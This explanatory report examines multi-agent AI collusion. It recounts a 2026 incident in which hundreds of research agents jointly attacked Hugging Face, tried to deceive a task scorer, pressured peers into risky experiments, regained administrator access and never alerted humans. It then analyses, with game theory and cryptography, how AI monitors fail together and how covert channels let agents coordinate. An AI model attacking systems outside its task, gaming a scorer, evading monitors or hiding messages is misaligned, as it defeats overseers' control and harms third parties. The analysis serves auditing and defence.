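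Unlike the agent that can reach a safe's dial but doesn't know the code, these agents already had the flag they needed, but they believed the scorer would reject it. Each could have won on its own by submitting it, yet hundreds of them spent days trying to remove an obstacle that didn't exist. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems, but by 13 July they had found no general way to deceive it. The investigators didn't closely examine what agents did at the end of their runs, so it's possible that some submitted the flag anyway and passed.

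The group's size did little to prevent this mistake, probably because nearly all its members ran on the same model and relied on the same paper. The group corrected errors better when its members had different observations. For example, the agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning. When one agent predicted the next wave of resets from very little evidence, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. But a later forecast, also wrong, persuaded several agents to hurry their plans.

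The case barely tests shared randomness, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to predict the agents' choices, so the agents had little need to be unpredictable. They wrote in plain, if heavily abbreviated, English. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced odd network activity to agents using an earlier board of this kind and decided that they didn't have to stop the run. OpenAI replaced the shared service on 6 July after an outage, which wiped that board, but it didn't detect the July activity until 19 July.

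They did use cryptography to let readers check who had sent a message. Some agents began signing important messages on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and they signed 429 messages. A signature proves that two messages come from the same sender, which helps with giving orders, but it doesn't hide a plan or supply a secret coin toss. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

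### Why so many joined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly. No person had told them to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the labels in detail.

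| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents that joined hoped to find something that would help with their own task. Joining took little generosity, so the high participation rate isn't strong evidence that agents will make sacrifices for a group.

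The better evidence comes from experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task so that the others could learn something. A number of agents volunteered, and some crashed or ended their own runs. Several wrote in their reasoning that the result would help their peers and not themselves. But recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag.

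How much an agent must care about others to volunteer depends on what it thinks it is giving up. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 other agents, or 0.3 expected passes in total. An agent that puts its own chance at 2% should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a fifteenth of its own, but for an agent with a 50% chance, the threshold rises to 1.7 times its own. Most of the volunteers that Wijk and colleagues describe were closer to the 2% agent, although they also report one with a very large budget left that was persuaded to stop early.

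Agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, another agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when a different agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

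Willingness also seems to depend heavily on how a company sets up its agents. The agents in this test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI later built a test of how often agents taking ExploitGym compromise systems they should leave alone. In preliminary results, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own finding, but if it is right, the 90% figure applies to these agents in this setting and is weak evidence of how the same models behave in ordinary use.

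### Pressure without penalties

The main coordinator appointed some agents as recruiters to persuade others to run the risky experiments. When one agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, a recruiter replied that it had nothing to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The agent was reluctant but reasoned that it should go ahead out of fairness. It seems to have run the experiment, though the investigators aren't certain. When others urged the agent with the very large budget to sacrifice its run, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

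These are arguments and reminders rather than punishments. It is hard to find anything that would have made an agent comply if it refused. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared its own attempt, but dropped it minutes before submitting because it decided the danger to its task was too great. Wijk and colleagues report no penalty for this agent or for the one that stayed out of the attack.

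Agents had few ways to punish each other on the board. Any agent that reached it could read everything on it, so the group couldn't withhold its findings from a member that broke a promise. Some agents tried to delete or edit messages, but the investigators saw none succeed. Until agents began signing messages, anyone could post under any name, which would have made it hard to shun a particular agent.

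No one enforced the rules about shared work either. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. The investigators found a few direct trades, such as an offer to run a useful process for another agent if it did the same in return, but these were a very small part of the activity.

Despite this, Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding. An agent could have read everybody else's results and worked only on its own task, yet most shared what they found, often with no benefit to themselves. Posting a result takes little effort, and the agents' goals hardly conflicted, so most of the group's cooperation was probably close to self-enforcing. But the risky experiments required real sacrifices, so recruiters had to apply pressure, and some agents wavered. If more of the plan had depended on such sacrifices, the lack of an enforcer might have mattered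 a great deal.

### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. None of the eleven agents that the investigators' analysis picked out as the attack's most important coordinators was still running after the early hours of that day. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Activity on the board fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

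The group appears to have collapsed because it lost its leaders, but this is uncertain. Many ordinary members stopped at the same time as the coordinators, and the attack had produced little of use for deceiving the scorer, so interest might have faded anyway. On 13 July, another agent began coordinating, and the remaining agents gained administrator access to the service that hosted their board. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain that access. The group's work could therefore continue after its coordinators stopped and, to some extent, after its members did.

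Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several intermediate goals that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. They say they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents.

### How far the evidence goes

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a small part themselves. They left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the investigators warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents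 had misled them on purpose.

The investigators took 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action behind them, and found a likely author for six more. The counts of messages and participants are therefore fairly reliable. The accounts of motives are less so, because they rest on an AI system's reading of another AI system's reasoning. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

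OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June, though nearly all of their data dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't rerun any of the events to see what would have changed the outcome.

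A bigger limit is that these agents had almost no reason to betray one another. The scorer judged each agent separately, so one agent's pass did not hurt the others, unlike a price cut in the pricing game. Nobody on the board is known to have been a decoy working for OpenAI, and no overseer offered a reward for informing. The case is good evidence that similar agents with a common aim can organise quickly and on a large scale, but weak evidence about agents whose interests conflict.

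### The wiki posts

In September 2026, the site collusion.wiki reported a second case, in which AI agents made about 18,000 posts, most of them on an old, little-used German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. The site describes this as credible, partly because almost all the edits came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. It also says this group was probably distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

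The wiki agents had to look up facts on the web, usually to answer a series of five questions. They had plenty of time for the first question but often only about a minute for each later one, and many got questions that other agents had already answered. Sharing an answer took little effort and helped the next agent a lot. The agents began posting useful links on 24 May and began messaging each other in large numbers on 16 June. Over the following week they made around 13,000 edits. In all, they used more than 3,700 different names.

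As on the July board, the agents asked for help and pooled their results, and one agent could succeed without making another worse off. When an administrator began deleting pages, one agent noticed the order of the deletions and made a backup that would survive longer. People at OpenAI appear to have started visiting the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped almost completely the next day. The paper infers that OpenAI stepped in. If so, a company that noticed this kind of coordination could end it within a day, at least on that site.

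The wiki posts are public, so anyone can check them, whereas OpenAI controls the transcripts from July. But the posts don't include the agents' reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which agents meant to cooperate. A post that seems meant to help other agents might have been a note that an agent left for itself.

The two cases also aren't independent. OpenAI found that some of its models had occasionally learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. It believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. So although the July agents were launched separately, they shared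 a history, and agents from a developer that trains its models differently might have taken much longer to find each other, or not used the board at all.

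## Assuming perfect coordination of attackers and of defenders

An auditor usually can't predict how well a group of agents will coordinate. OpenAI's agents organised an attack within days in July 2026, yet pairs of coding agents from the year before mostly failed to add two features to one program. A common workaround is to assume perfect coordination and keep track of which way the assumption errs. On this view, real coalitions can only do worse than assumed, so the assumption is cautious for an adversarial coalition, whose joint action the auditor wants to rule out, and optimistic for a defensive coalition, whose joint action the auditor relies on.

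The view is right about defenders but only partly right about attackers, because the finding that attackers cannot force harm already relies on defenders coordinating well.

### Why the effectivity function is an upper bound

Let Σ be the set of all joint strategies of a coalition C, and let W ⊆ Σ be the set of those that its members can in fact agree on and carry out. If C can in practice guarantee an outcome in a set X, then W contains a joint strategy s that leads to an outcome in X whatever the others do. Since s also belongs to Σ, C is alpha-effective for X. So the effectivity function includes everything that a real coalition can guarantee.

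The same argument works for degrees of success. Kroupa and Teheux give each outcome a score f between 0 and 1 and measure a coalition's power by the highest score it can guarantee:

E(C, f) = max over s of min over t of f(o(s, t))

Here t is a joint strategy of everyone outside C. A group that must choose s from W can't guarantee a higher score than one that can choose from all of Σ, because a maximum over fewer options is never higher.

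The same holds if the score is the chance of winning, provided that Σ includes random strategies. In the two-door game, no fixed plan guarantees the team a win, but the team wins a quarter of the time if each member secretly flips a separate coin. The ordinary yes-or-no effectivity function therefore limits what a group can guarantee, but not how often it might succeed.

In the example with an overseer who can freeze any payment, if the three purchasing agents can't force a payment through with perfect coordination, they can't do it with poor coordination either. But under majority vote, agents 1 and 2 have the votes to stop a fraudulent payment and may fail to use them, as with the forged invoice.

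The proof lets t range over a fixed set of replies, which contains everything the others could do. But the others may also be unable to coordinate some of their joint strategies. Removing those replies leaves the minimum with fewer cases to cover, so it can rise but not fall. Limits on the attackers' coordination can therefore reduce what the attackers can guarantee, while limits on the defenders' coordination can increase it. The effectivity function ignores both limits, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A lone intruder has nobody to coordinate with, so only the error about the defenders matters, and the effectivity function can understate the danger.

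The bound also depends on a complete game form, since attackers may have moves or channels that the auditor left out.

### What "the attackers cannot force harm" assumes

Let H be the set of harmful outcomes, s a joint strategy of the attackers, and t a joint strategy of the defenders, who are all the other players. The attackers are alpha-effective for harm if

∃s ∀t : o(s, t) ∈ H

The denial of this is

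∀s ∃t : o(s, t) ∉ H

which is the definition of beta-effectiveness, applied to the defenders and the safe outcomes. So "the attackers cannot force harm" means exactly the same as "for every attack, the defenders have a joint reply that avoids harm".

The reply can differ for each attack, so the defenders may have to identify the attack, agree on the right reply, and carry it out in time. If they were alpha-effective for safety, defending could demand less of them, because one joint strategy fixed in advance would be enough.

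Suppose an intruder picks one of two doors, and two guards each pick a door to stand at without seeing the intruder's choice. It takes both guards to stop the intruder. This is the two-door game with the guards as the team. The intruder cannot guarantee getting in, because both guards might be at whichever door the intruder picks.

| How the guards choose | How often the intruder gets in |
|---|---|
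| Both always stand at door 1, and the intruder knows it | always |
| Each tosses a separate secret coin | 3/4 |
| They share one secret coin | 1/2 |
| Both see the intruder's door first and go there | never |

An auditor could correctly say that the intruder cannot force entry in all four cases, but the intruder gets in three times out of four against guards who randomise independently.

Basilico and colleagues mention defenders who share a goal but can't coordinate as a realistic use of their theory. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues studied this problem directly in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*. To maximise security, multiple defenders must perfectly synchronise their random allocations of resources, but in practice they don't, for example when protecting the port of Boston. The researchers call the resulting loss the price of miscoordination. They found that it can be extremely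 high in the worst case, and is smaller but still significant in simulations.

*Value Coalition Logic* (2026) states that if the attackers can force an outcome in a set A, then every set that the defenders can force must overlap A. This follows from superadditivity, since no group can force the empty set. The converse is false, because a group can't always force a set that overlaps every set its opponents can force. In the example with two guards, the intruder can force only the trivial set {entry, stopped}, which overlaps {stopped}, but the guards can't force {stopped} from any fixed positions.

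A stricter test for attackers doesn't solve this. *Beyond Ability* proposes that designers who want to contain an AI system should check that it can neither force a breach nor guarantee that there is none, since it could use the second power as leverage. The paper calls the absence of both powers Full Inability. But if there are two doors and one guard, and one guard is enough to stop the intruder, neither the intruder nor the guard can guarantee that entry succeeds or that it fails, so both pass the test. The paper notes that, in general, Full Inability on one side doesn't restrict what the other side can do.

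### When the defenders can see the attack

In some procedures, seeing the opponent's plan gives a player no extra power to force an outcome. Gurvich and Naumova (2022), in *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms*, call a plan that depends on the opponent's known strategy a response strategy. In what they call a tight game form, a player can secure with a fixed strategy anything it can secure with a response strategy. For two opposed groups, this is the maximality that Keiding and Peleg require, meaning that if the attackers cannot force harm, the defenders can force safety.

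Procedures like chess, in which the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, have this property. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) states it for any finite procedure of this kind. Peleg's second shirt example is one such procedure, and another is a situation where an intruder has to walk up to a door in plain view before the guards move.

A company can make its own system more like this by having the payment system put each request in a queue, show it to every monitor, and pay only after each monitor has had a turn to object. An auditor who finds that the requesting agents cannot force a bad payment may then conclude that the monitors can force it to fail. However, they can do so only in the sense of the definition. The queue gives the monitors the information they need, but they still have to agree on a plan and follow it.

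### Replies that defenders would not choose

Cooperative game theorists met the same difficulty when they measured what a group could earn by breaking away from an arrangement. In *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (2024), a group's alpha value is the highest total payoff it can get if everyone else responds in the way that is worst for it. This is pessimistic only about the group that leaves. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that the alpha version produces the largest possible core, or set of stable arrangements. An arrangement counts as stable whenever the others could make each departure unprofitable, even if they would never choose to do so.

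Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, object that the alpha test considers replies that the other players would not rationally choose. They propose a second test that considers only credible replies, which leave the responding players no worse off than they were originally.

Suppose two purchasing agents try to steal £5,000, and the only way to stop them is to shut down all payments for a day, which costs the company £200,000. The agents cannot force the theft, because the company could shut down payments. But it probably wouldn't, so the agents would get the money. Requiring credibility in this sense can also be too strict for security work, where a company may well accept a small loss to prevent a large one. It is better for the auditor to find out what the company would do.

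### A claim that is cautious on both sides

An auditor can avoid relying on either group's coordination by assuming that the attackers coordinate perfectly and that the defenders do only what they would do by default. Let d be this default. The claim is then that every joint attack fails against it:

∀s : o(s, d) ∉ H

It is the strongest of three claims that an auditor might make about the same system.

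| Claim | Formula | What the defenders must do |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers cannot force harm | ∀s ∃t : o(s, t) ∉ H | Find a joint reply to each attack and carry it out |
| The defenders can force safety | ∃t ∀s : o(s, t) ∉ H | Agree on a suitable joint strategy and keep to it |
| The default defence is safe | ∀s : o(s, d) ∉ H | Carry on as usual |

If the default defence d is safe, the defenders have a joint strategy that forces safety, namely d. If they have such a strategy, they can use it as their reply to every attack, so the attackers cannot force harm. Neither implication holds in reverse. In the two-door game, the intruder cannot force harm, but the guards have no joint strategy that forces safety, so their default defence is not safe either.

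The third claim resembles t-immunity, an idea that game theorists developed for systems in which some participants are faulty or hostile. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) credits it to Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern, who published it in 2006. A combination of strategies is t-immune if, whenever up to t players depart from it, nobody else ends up worse off. *Gamu Blue* (2024), a tool for checking such properties, spells out the condition: for every set T of at most t players, every joint strategy s′ of T, and every player i outside T,

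u_i(s′, the others' prescribed strategies) ≥ u_i(everyone's prescribed strategies)

The players outside T keep to their prescribed strategies and do not coordinate a response. Those inside T may do anything, and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds that the condition that nobody else ends up worse off must hold even if the players in T can communicate. For an audit, the corresponding condition is that no harmful outcome occurs.

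Immunity concerns whether a departure hurts those who stay, while stability tests for coalitions check whether a group would gain by departing. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describes people at a bargaining table where no coalition gains by leaving, but a single departure can hurt those who stay. A test based on gains would miss an agent that leaves by mistake or because an outsider has planted an instruction in its inbox.

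Since d is a strategy, it can include responses to what the attackers do. If a monitor always freezes a payment when an alarm sounds, the auditor counts that response in full. But if three monitors would have to invent a joint response during an attack, the auditor counts only what they would really do. If the default is partly random, the auditor can calculate the probability of safety against each joint attack and report the lowest. For the guards with separate coins, the lowest is 1/4.

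This approach has two drawbacks. The auditor has to find out what the defenders do, which the permission files don't show, and retest them when a model or prompt changes. The default must also include how the defenders react to deception, because attackers may send them a false all-clear. Someone who knows only the permissions can still make the first two claims, but those claims give much less reason to rely on the system.

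### Five monitors

Suppose five AI monitors watch a payment system, and any three of them can block a payment by objecting. Each responds to a fraudulent payment with probability 0.8. The monitors don't need to agree on a plan or send each other messages, so this is an easy case for a defensive coalition.

If the monitors fail independently, the chance that at least three respond is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

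If the five monitors always fail together, they respond as one monitor would, so the chance is 0.8. If only three are on duty and they fail independently, all three have to respond, and the chance is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

| Circumstances | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|
| Five on duty, failing independently | 0.94 |
| Five on duty, all failing together | 0.80 |
| Five on duty, failing independently, but three must pick the same one of two ways to block | 0.63 |
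| Three on duty, failing independently | 0.51 |

In the third row, each monitor that responds picks one of the two ways at random. In every row, any three monitors on duty are effective for blocking the payment, and the attackers cannot force it through. The effectivity function is the same throughout, although the monitors miss about 6% of fraudulent payments in the best case and 49% in the worst.

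The last row also covers a system with five monitors on duty, two of which the attackers have taken over and keep silent. If the attackers take over a third, the remaining two can no longer block anything. An auditor following the idea of t-immunity would therefore calculate the chance for each number of monitors the attackers might take over.

These figures are averages over fraudulent payments, but attackers choose which payments to attempt. Suppose all five monitors miss the same 20% of frauds because none of them recognises forged invoices from new suppliers. Attackers who discover this will submit only these invoices, and the chance of blocking falls from 0.8 to 0. If the monitors instead fail independently and at random, no type of fraud always succeeds, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.94 chance of being blocked and failure has no consequences, they have about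 a 45% chance of getting at least one payment through in ten tries.

### How often AI monitors fail together

Extra critics or monitors protect against a joint scheme only if they differ from each other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares layers of protection to slices of cheese with holes, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

Engineers have long known that things built separately can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability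 less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

Language models that judge other models' answers show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from or contradicts the other. On the main dataset, the majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy. Kohli estimates that the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested a panel of 32 on the same kind of task and still found only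 about two effective votes.

Better models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using monitors from different companies didn't help much, since the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

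To see what a correlation of 0.56 could mean for the five monitors, suppose that 56% of the time they all succeed or fail together, and otherwise they act independently. The chance of blocking is then

0.56 × 0.80 + 0.44 × 0.94 ≈ 0.86

However, the correlation alone doesn't determine this chance. Suppose instead that all five monitors respond two-thirds of the time, and exactly two, picked at random, respond the rest of the time. Each monitor still responds with probability 0.8, and the correlation falls to about 0.38, but the monitors now block only 67% of fraudulent payments. No pattern of failures gives a lower figure when each monitor responds 80% of the time. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found in their data that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

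All this evidence comes from models that judge text or write programs, not from monitors facing attackers. In Kohli's study, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. Monitors may share fewer errors on clear-cut fraud. But nobody in these experiments searched for the judges' common weaknesses, as an attacker would.

A more varied group of monitors can be more independent, but it is sometimes less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. In the 32-judge study, replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker ones improved both independence and accuracy.

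Monitors that rely on different information may be a better solution. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes redundancy, where several barriers can do the same job, from functional independence. In an underground experiment, pressure relief, oxygen monitoring, ventilation and access control can all limit the same accident, but each measures or controls a different quantity. For payments, one monitor might read the agents' messages, another check the supplier against a public register, and a third compare the bank account with earlier invoices. A forged invoice might fool a language model, but it wouldn't change the register.

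Even this doesn't guarantee independence. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether fixed rules and language models make separate errors when they screen agents' actions. Its attempt to separate the effect of hard cases from other causes of shared errors was inconclusive. An auditor would do best to run all five monitors on the same attempted frauds and count how often at least three object. Testing the monitors separately would give 0.8 for each, which fits every row of the table.

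## Where the worst-case reading of attackers misleads

Suppose an auditor tests every joint attack against what the defenders would really do, instead of relying on them to coordinate. The auditor still assumes the attackers can carry out any joint strategy available to them. This assumption is reasonable because estimates of how well agents coordinate go out of date quickly, and a bound that ignores coordination skill avoids that problem.

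An estimate of how well agents coordinate can become wrong when the model changes. When Berdoz and colleagues had agents try to agree on a number, groups running on the larger of two models succeeded about four times as often as groups running on the smaller one. An auditor who cleared a payment system because its agents rarely agreed would have to test it again after every update. But if the system requires three signatures, the auditor can conclude that no two agents can release money, however skilled they become.

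This defence concerns only the attackers' skill at coordinating. The bound can still mislead an auditor who has the wrong list of moves and players, wants to know whether isolating the agents helps, has many systems to compare, or faces attackers that succeed often but not always.

### Moves and players left out of the model

Two agents can move money only if both use the payment channel, red or blue, that the overseer isn't inspecting that day. Agent 1 can see which channel that is, but agent 2 can't, and the auditor's model includes no way for agent 1 to tell it. Agent 2 therefore has only two strategies, "red" and "blue", and the pair can't guarantee an uninspected transfer. Then the agents discover that both can read the file names in a shared folder. Agent 2 gains a third strategy, "use the colour in the newest file name", and the pair can now guarantee the transfer. The auditor's bound,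 though correct for the game form, didn't hold for the system because the model omitted the shared folder.

An auditor can also leave out a player. Suppose a payment needs one signature from a purchasing agent and one from a manager, and a help-desk assistant can reset the manager's password. If the agent persuades the assistant to reset it, the agent can supply both signatures, and the assistant may not know what it is helping with.

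Deciding in advance which agents might collude is also risky. *Who Else Is In?* calls the search for a willing partner "collusion initiation" and describes how agents can use vague language to make an approach deniable. In the earlier recruitment example, an agent gained 5 from a recruit and lost 20 if reported, so asking was worthwhile only if the other agent was at least 80% likely to be willing. If a hint is so vague that an unwilling agent reports it only one time in ten, the expected loss from approaching an unwilling agent falls to 2. Hinting is then worthwhile if the other agent is more than 2/7, or about 29%, likely to be willing, provided that a willing agent understands the hint.

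Any model that treated OpenAI's agents as working separately would have left out the July 2026 message board, which *Colosseum* cites as a case of possible collusion.

An auditor can reduce this risk by assuming a private channel between every pair of agents and counting everyone who can affect the system as a player. This errs on the side of caution, because giving a coalition more strategies never shrinks the list of outcomes it can force. But the auditor can only add moves that somebody has thought of. Whether an agent can break into a server depends on its skill, which the permission files don't record. So the list of moves goes out of date as models improve, just as a measured rate of coordination does, and the defence of worst-case analysis fails on this point.

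### Cutting a channel can leave the effectivity function unchanged

In the two-door game, an overseer who stops the teammates from sharing a secret coin halves their success rate but does not change the effectivity function.

If a coalition C uses a communication channel only before all agents move simultaneously, the channel doesn't change the effectivity function. Whatever C's members say, they then play some joint strategy s. If their plan guarantees an outcome in X, s must produce an outcome in X against every joint strategy t that the others might play. But s was already one of C's joint strategies, so C was effective for X without the channel.

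*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that the structure of agents' interactions determines whether collusion is feasible. Its remedies include single-round procedures similar to sealed-bid auctions and message formats that allow only what the task needs. A company that restricts messages this way may make collusion much harder, but an auditor who compares the effectivity functions before and after may find no benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of the restriction.

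The auditor can detect the loss of a channel that carries information about the other side's moves, like the file names in the shared folder, by including the channel in the game form. But many coalition logics assume that members always pool what they know, so the auditor can't detect even this loss when using them.

### One adversary or several

Cryptographers made a similar assumption for decades before some of them noticed what it left out. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their inputs or relying on a trusted third party. A protocol is secure if cheating parties can achieve nothing in it that they couldn't achieve in an ideal procedure, such as an auction in which a perfectly honest auctioneer collects the bids. Standard definitions let one adversary control all the cheating parties, see everything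 they see and choose all their moves.

Canetti and Vald (2012), in *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries*, argue that giving all cheating parties a single controller looks cautious but can't express limits on what separate cheaters share. The standard definition does this in the ideal procedure as well as the real protocol, which they explain can weaken the guarantee. Suppose bidders sit in separate rooms, and the protocol happens to let two of them pass notes. The standard definition treats this as harmless because a single adversary in the ideal auction would already know what both bidders know, even though the notes give two real bidders a way to rig the auction.

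*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) uses a card game to show the difference between cheaters controlled by a single adversary and cheaters who are separate. A dealer privately gives player 1 three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of the first card, then player 2 guesses the second and player 3 the third. Suppose players 1 and 2 are cheating. If a single adversary controls both, it has seen the cards, so both always guess correctly. If they are separate, player 2 hears only player 1's guess. A guess that is always correct reveals nothing about the second card, so player 2 is right half the time. Player 1 could announce the second card's colour instead, but would then be right only half the time. No code lets both guess correctly more than half the time, because whenever player 1 is right, player 2 has learned only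 the first card's colour.

In a collusion-free protocol, every group of separate cheats must have separate counterparts in the ideal procedure who do equally well. Let A stand for a cheating program in the real protocol, S for one in the ideal procedure, and ≈ for results that no efficient test can tell apart:

single adversary:  ∀A ∃S : real(A) ≈ ideal(S)

collusion-free:  ∀A₁, …, Aₖ ∃S₁, …, Sₖ : real(A₁, …, Aₖ) ≈ ideal(S₁, …, Sₖ)

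The programs S₁ to Sₖ can't communicate while the protocol runs, except through the moves it allows. Cheaters can still plan together beforehand and share information afterwards. A protocol that meets the definition gives separate cheaters no new way to coordinate, though it doesn't stop them from cheating.

### What a collusion-free protocol requires

Secure protocols need random-looking messages, and cheats can hide other messages in them without anyone being able to tell. Lepinski and colleagues therefore prevent hidden messages instead of trying to detect them:

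1. The players make all the protocol's random choices before the game begins. Cheats can hide messages at this stage, but they have no cards to tell each other about yet.
2. Each player writes a random string for every other player and seals it in an envelope. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one. Each player's secret key depends on the strings it receives, including at least one from an honest player, so a fellow cheat can't know the key in advance.
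3. Once the game starts, all communication is public, and each move a player might choose allows exactly one valid message. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

Lepinski and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, such protocols exist for every finite game in which all actions are public, such as poker. They also prove that the result fails in general if any of three conditions is missing.

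The first condition is a physically private channel, such as the envelopes. If every message is public, cheats can agree on random numbers beforehand and each run a copy of the same attack program. The copies receive the same messages and random numbers, so they always make consistent choices, and the cheats act as one adversary. Copies of a language model that read the same log could do much the same if their output were fully determined by the log and a shared random seed.

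The game must also be finite. In an endless series of card games, player 1 can use its guesses as a code to reveal what was in its envelopes, one bit per game. Revealing a 256-bit key takes 256 games, after which player 2 can work out everything player 1 can.

Finally, actions must be public. In ordinary poker, everyone sees which cards a player replaces. Lepinski and colleagues describe a variant in which the others learn only how many cards a player replaces. No collusion-free protocol exists for this variant, because the protocol's messages must encode the hidden choice, and a cheating player can pick the choice whose encoding signals something to a partner.

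Envelopes are hard to use over a network. In *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, shelat and Visconti replace them with a mediator that relays every message and adds fresh randomness, which destroys anything hidden in the old randomness. Their motivating example is a US radio spectrum auction. Bidders in an earlier auction had signalled to each other through their bids, and the auctioneer had since introduced rules to prevent this, but a carelessly designed cryptographic protocol could let bidders signal again.

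In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues extended the method to any joint computation. They suggest that cryptographers had largely ignored the problem on the assumption that dishonest parties were communicating elsewhere anyway. They also closed most of a remaining gap. A cheat could signal by choosing which round to quit in, which conveys about 10 bits in a protocol with 1,024 rounds. In their version, the others learn only at the end that somebody quit, which conveys a single bit.

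A protocol can be collusion-free and still make a small outside channel more dangerous. In *Collusion-Preserving Computation*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe a mediator that accepts a message from player 1, returns a random password half as long, and gives the message to player 2 in exchange for the password. If the message has 256 bits and the password 128, player 2 has almost no chance of guessing the password without another channel. With a channel that carries 128 bits, player 1 can send the password and player 2 can collect the whole message. A shared file store that opens a file for anyone with the right link has the same weakness, and the file can be much larger than the link. Alwen and colleagues propose a stricter standard that rules this out by comparing the real and ideal procedures when the cheating players have the same outside channel in both.

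In *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020) replaced the mediator with public broadcasts and trusted hardware. Their guarantee holds only if nobody quits, so they added penalties that make quitting unprofitable.

All these guarantees cover only the protocol's own messages. Lepinski and colleagues note that players could still signal by timing their messages or by coughing. Language-model agents usually also have far more freedom in what they write than the players in these protocols. Chu estimates that a hidden channel's capacity grows with a message's length and its unpredictability, which is typically several bits per token. A 200-token message could therefore carry hundreds of hidden bits, while a form with one yes-or-no field can carry only one.

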